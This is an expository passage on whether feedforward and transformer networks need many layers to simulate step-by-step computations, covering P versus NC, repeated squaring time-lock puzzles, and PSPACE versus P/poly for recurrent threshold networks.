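It is harder to prove that unrestricted networks need many layers, partly because a task described step by step may have a shortcut. For example, one can find what stands on a chess square after n moves by looking up the last move that touched it. If a piece left the square, it is empty. If a piece arrived, one then has to find what stood on the piece's previous square just before that move. Each question points to an earlier one, and the distance these pointers reach can be doubled every round, so ten rounds are enough even after 1,000 moves, provided the move list writes out special moves such as castling in full.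 By contrast, *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent* (Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) claims that following n moves of a chess game needs depth proportional to n, since each position depends on the one before.

The conjecture that some computations have no such shortcut is called P ≠ NC. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time polynomial in the input length n. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth at most a fixed power of log n. For a million-bit input, log₂ n is about 20, so a depth of (log₂ n)² is about 400 levels of gates. Threshold circuits can simulate ReLU networks whose weights have polynomially many digits, so the conjecture also implies that such networks cannot carry out every polynomial-time computation if their width is polynomial and their depth is at most a fixed power of log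 n.

*Looped Transformers* describes a similar equivalence, proved by Merrill and Sabharwal, for looped transformers with polynomially many blank positions as working space. If the number of loops grows like a fixed power of log n, these models recognise exactly the problems in uniform NC, where one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. With a constant number of loops, they recognise only problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve, however much working space they have.

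The main evidence for P ≠ NC comes from problems that are at least as hard to parallelise as anything in P. One is evaluating a given circuit on a given input. Any polynomial-time computation can be translated quickly, in parallel, into a circuit to evaluate, so a fast parallel method for this problem would give one for all of P. Nobody has found such a method in decades of trying. Ran Raz and Pierre McKenzie proved an analogous separation for circuits without NOT gates in 1999, showing that some functions have polynomial-size circuits of this kind but none with depth bounded by a power of log n.

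The conjecture leaves the number of necessary layers largely open, since it would still be true if every T-step computation had a polynomial-width network with √T layers.

The AI proofs of November 2026 do not settle whether P ≠ NC. Aaronson reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower bounds on circuit size for the permanent of an n × n matrix are exponential in (log n)^(4/3) and (log n)^(5/4), respectively, up to constants in the exponent. These bounds apply to circuits of every depth. Depth is not even an obstacle for polynomials of moderate degree in circuits of additions and multiplications, since a theorem from 1983 shows that any polynomial-size circuit for such a polynomial can be flattened to a depth of order (log n)². OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication also limits the number of operations, not the number of layers. Aaronson had never expected a bound of that type to be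 much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, so the long failure to prove P ≠ NC is now weaker evidence that a proof is out of reach.

### Repeated squaring modulo a composite number

Cryptographers rely on a more specific conjecture about repeated squaring. The task starts with a value x and a number N = pq, the product of two large secret primes. Each step squares the current value and keeps the remainder on division by N, so T steps give x^(2^T) mod N. In a small example with N = 77 and x = 2, the first five results are 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4.

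Anyone who knows p and q can skip most of the squarings. If x shares no factor with N, powers of x modulo N depend only on the exponent's remainder modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). For N = 77, (p − 1)(q − 1) is 6 × 10 = 60. Since 2^1,000 leaves remainder 16 on division by 60, squaring 1,000 times starting from 2 gives 2^16 mod 77, which is 9. With a 2,048-bit N and T = 1 billion, the shortcut takes little more than 4,000 multiplications.

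Rivest, Shamir and Wagner conjectured in 1996 that, without p and q, no method of computing x^(2^T) mod N is substantially faster than T squarings one after another, even with many processors. They used this to build a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message for a chosen length of time. The sender computes x^(2^T) mod N with the shortcut and adds it to the message, and anyone else has to do the squarings to recover the message. *The Cost of Statistical Security in Proofs for Repeated Squaring* (Freitag and Komargodski, 2023) states a stronger form of the assumption, in which even checking a proposed answer takes as much parallel time as computing it.

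The pairing method fails here. Any k squarings combine into one short instruction, "raise to the power 2^k", but carrying it out still takes k squarings unless one can reduce the exponent.

The best evidence for the conjecture concerns generic algorithms, which add, multiply and compare numbers modulo N without using their digits. If such an algorithm performs at most r multiplications in a row, it computes a polynomial in x of degree at most 2^r, however many processors it uses. If r < T, this polynomial differs from x^(2^T), but the two could still agree modulo N for every x. For example, x^32 and x^2 agree modulo 77 for every x, because 32 − 2 = 30 is a multiple of both 7 − 1 and 11 − 1, so one squaring gives the same result as five. Anyone who finds such a coincidence for a large N can use it to factor N. Rotem and Segev, in *Generically speeding-up repeated squaring is equivalent to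 factoring* (2020), proved that a generic speed-up is as hard as factoring N, even with any polynomial number of processors and work done in advance.

This evidence depends on factoring being hard, and it doesn't cover algorithms that use the digits, as threshold circuits do. A threshold circuit of constant depth can multiply 2,048 copies of a 2,048-bit number and reduce the product modulo N, which amounts to 11 squarings at once. This reduces the number of layers from about T to about T/log n for an n-bit N, as it does for the triangle map at polynomial width. Nobody knows of a digit-based method that saves much more, and *Beyond Identity Creation* (November 2026) still assumes without proof that none exists. A proof would be a major result, because T squarings take polynomial time when T is polynomial in n, so showing that they need many layers would prove P ≠ NC.

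If the conjecture is true, a feedforward network of polynomial width needs a number of layers roughly proportional to T to perform T repeated squarings, so unrolling the iteration is close to optimal.

### Runs of exponential length

Composing functions takes only as many steps as there are functions in the input. A recurrent network with n threshold units can run for much longer, because its state is a list of n bits and it can pass through as many as 2^n states before one repeats. A binary counter comes close, using a few units per digit and flipping each digit when all the lower digits are 1. At a billion steps per second, a 40-digit counter runs for about 18 minutes before repeating, and a 100-digit counter runs for about 40 trillion years.

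Unrolling such a run takes a number of layers exponential in n. For the counter, adding the number of steps to the starting value gives the result directly. The general question is whether, for every network of this kind, a feedforward network with polynomial width and depth can predict the result of the run.

This is equivalent to the well-known open problem of whether P/poly contains PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One example is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A program can try every continuation in turn and reuse the same memory, though this takes exponential time. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit allowed for each input length. Feedforward networks of polynomial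 width and depth, with weights of polynomially many digits, solve exactly these problems.

Orponen (1996), in *The Computational Power of Discrete Hopfield Nets with Hidden Units*, proved that recurrent threshold networks of polynomial size compute exactly PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a separate network allowed for each input length. This holds even for Hopfield networks, where connections have the same weight in both directions. Polynomial-size feedforward networks can therefore compute the outcome of running any such network if and only if P/poly contains PSPACE. Most researchers believe that it does not. If it did, polynomial-size circuits would also solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

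Orponen showed that Hopfield networks compute only functions in P/poly if their weights are at most polynomial in n. When the units update one at a time, every change lowers a quantity called the energy. With small whole-number weights, the energy can drop only polynomially many times, so the run ends after polynomially many steps and unrolling it gives a feedforward network of polynomial depth. Very large weights allow exponentially many drops. Networks with one-way connections can run for a long time even with small weights, as the counter shows.

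A form of the exponential claim about depth could hold here. A feedforward network has at most as many units as its width times its depth. If predicting some of these runs takes exponentially many units, which is a stronger assumption than PSPACE lying outside P/poly, then any network of polynomial width must have a number of layers exponential in n, the size of the recurrent network. But the run can have up to 2^n steps, and even in this case the number of layers grows at most linearly with the number of steps, whereas Fein-Ashley's claim makes it grow exponentially.

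The limit on width is also essential. Given a transition table for all 2^n states, the pairing method covers 2^n steps in n rounds, each using one hidden layer of 8^n units. For n = 40, forty layers of about 10^36 units each can simulate about a trillion steps. If the rule is fixed and the designer already knows the outcome from every starting state, one hidden layer of 2^n units can look up the answer.

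The proofs of November 2026 leave this question open too, since it concerns circuits that work on bits.
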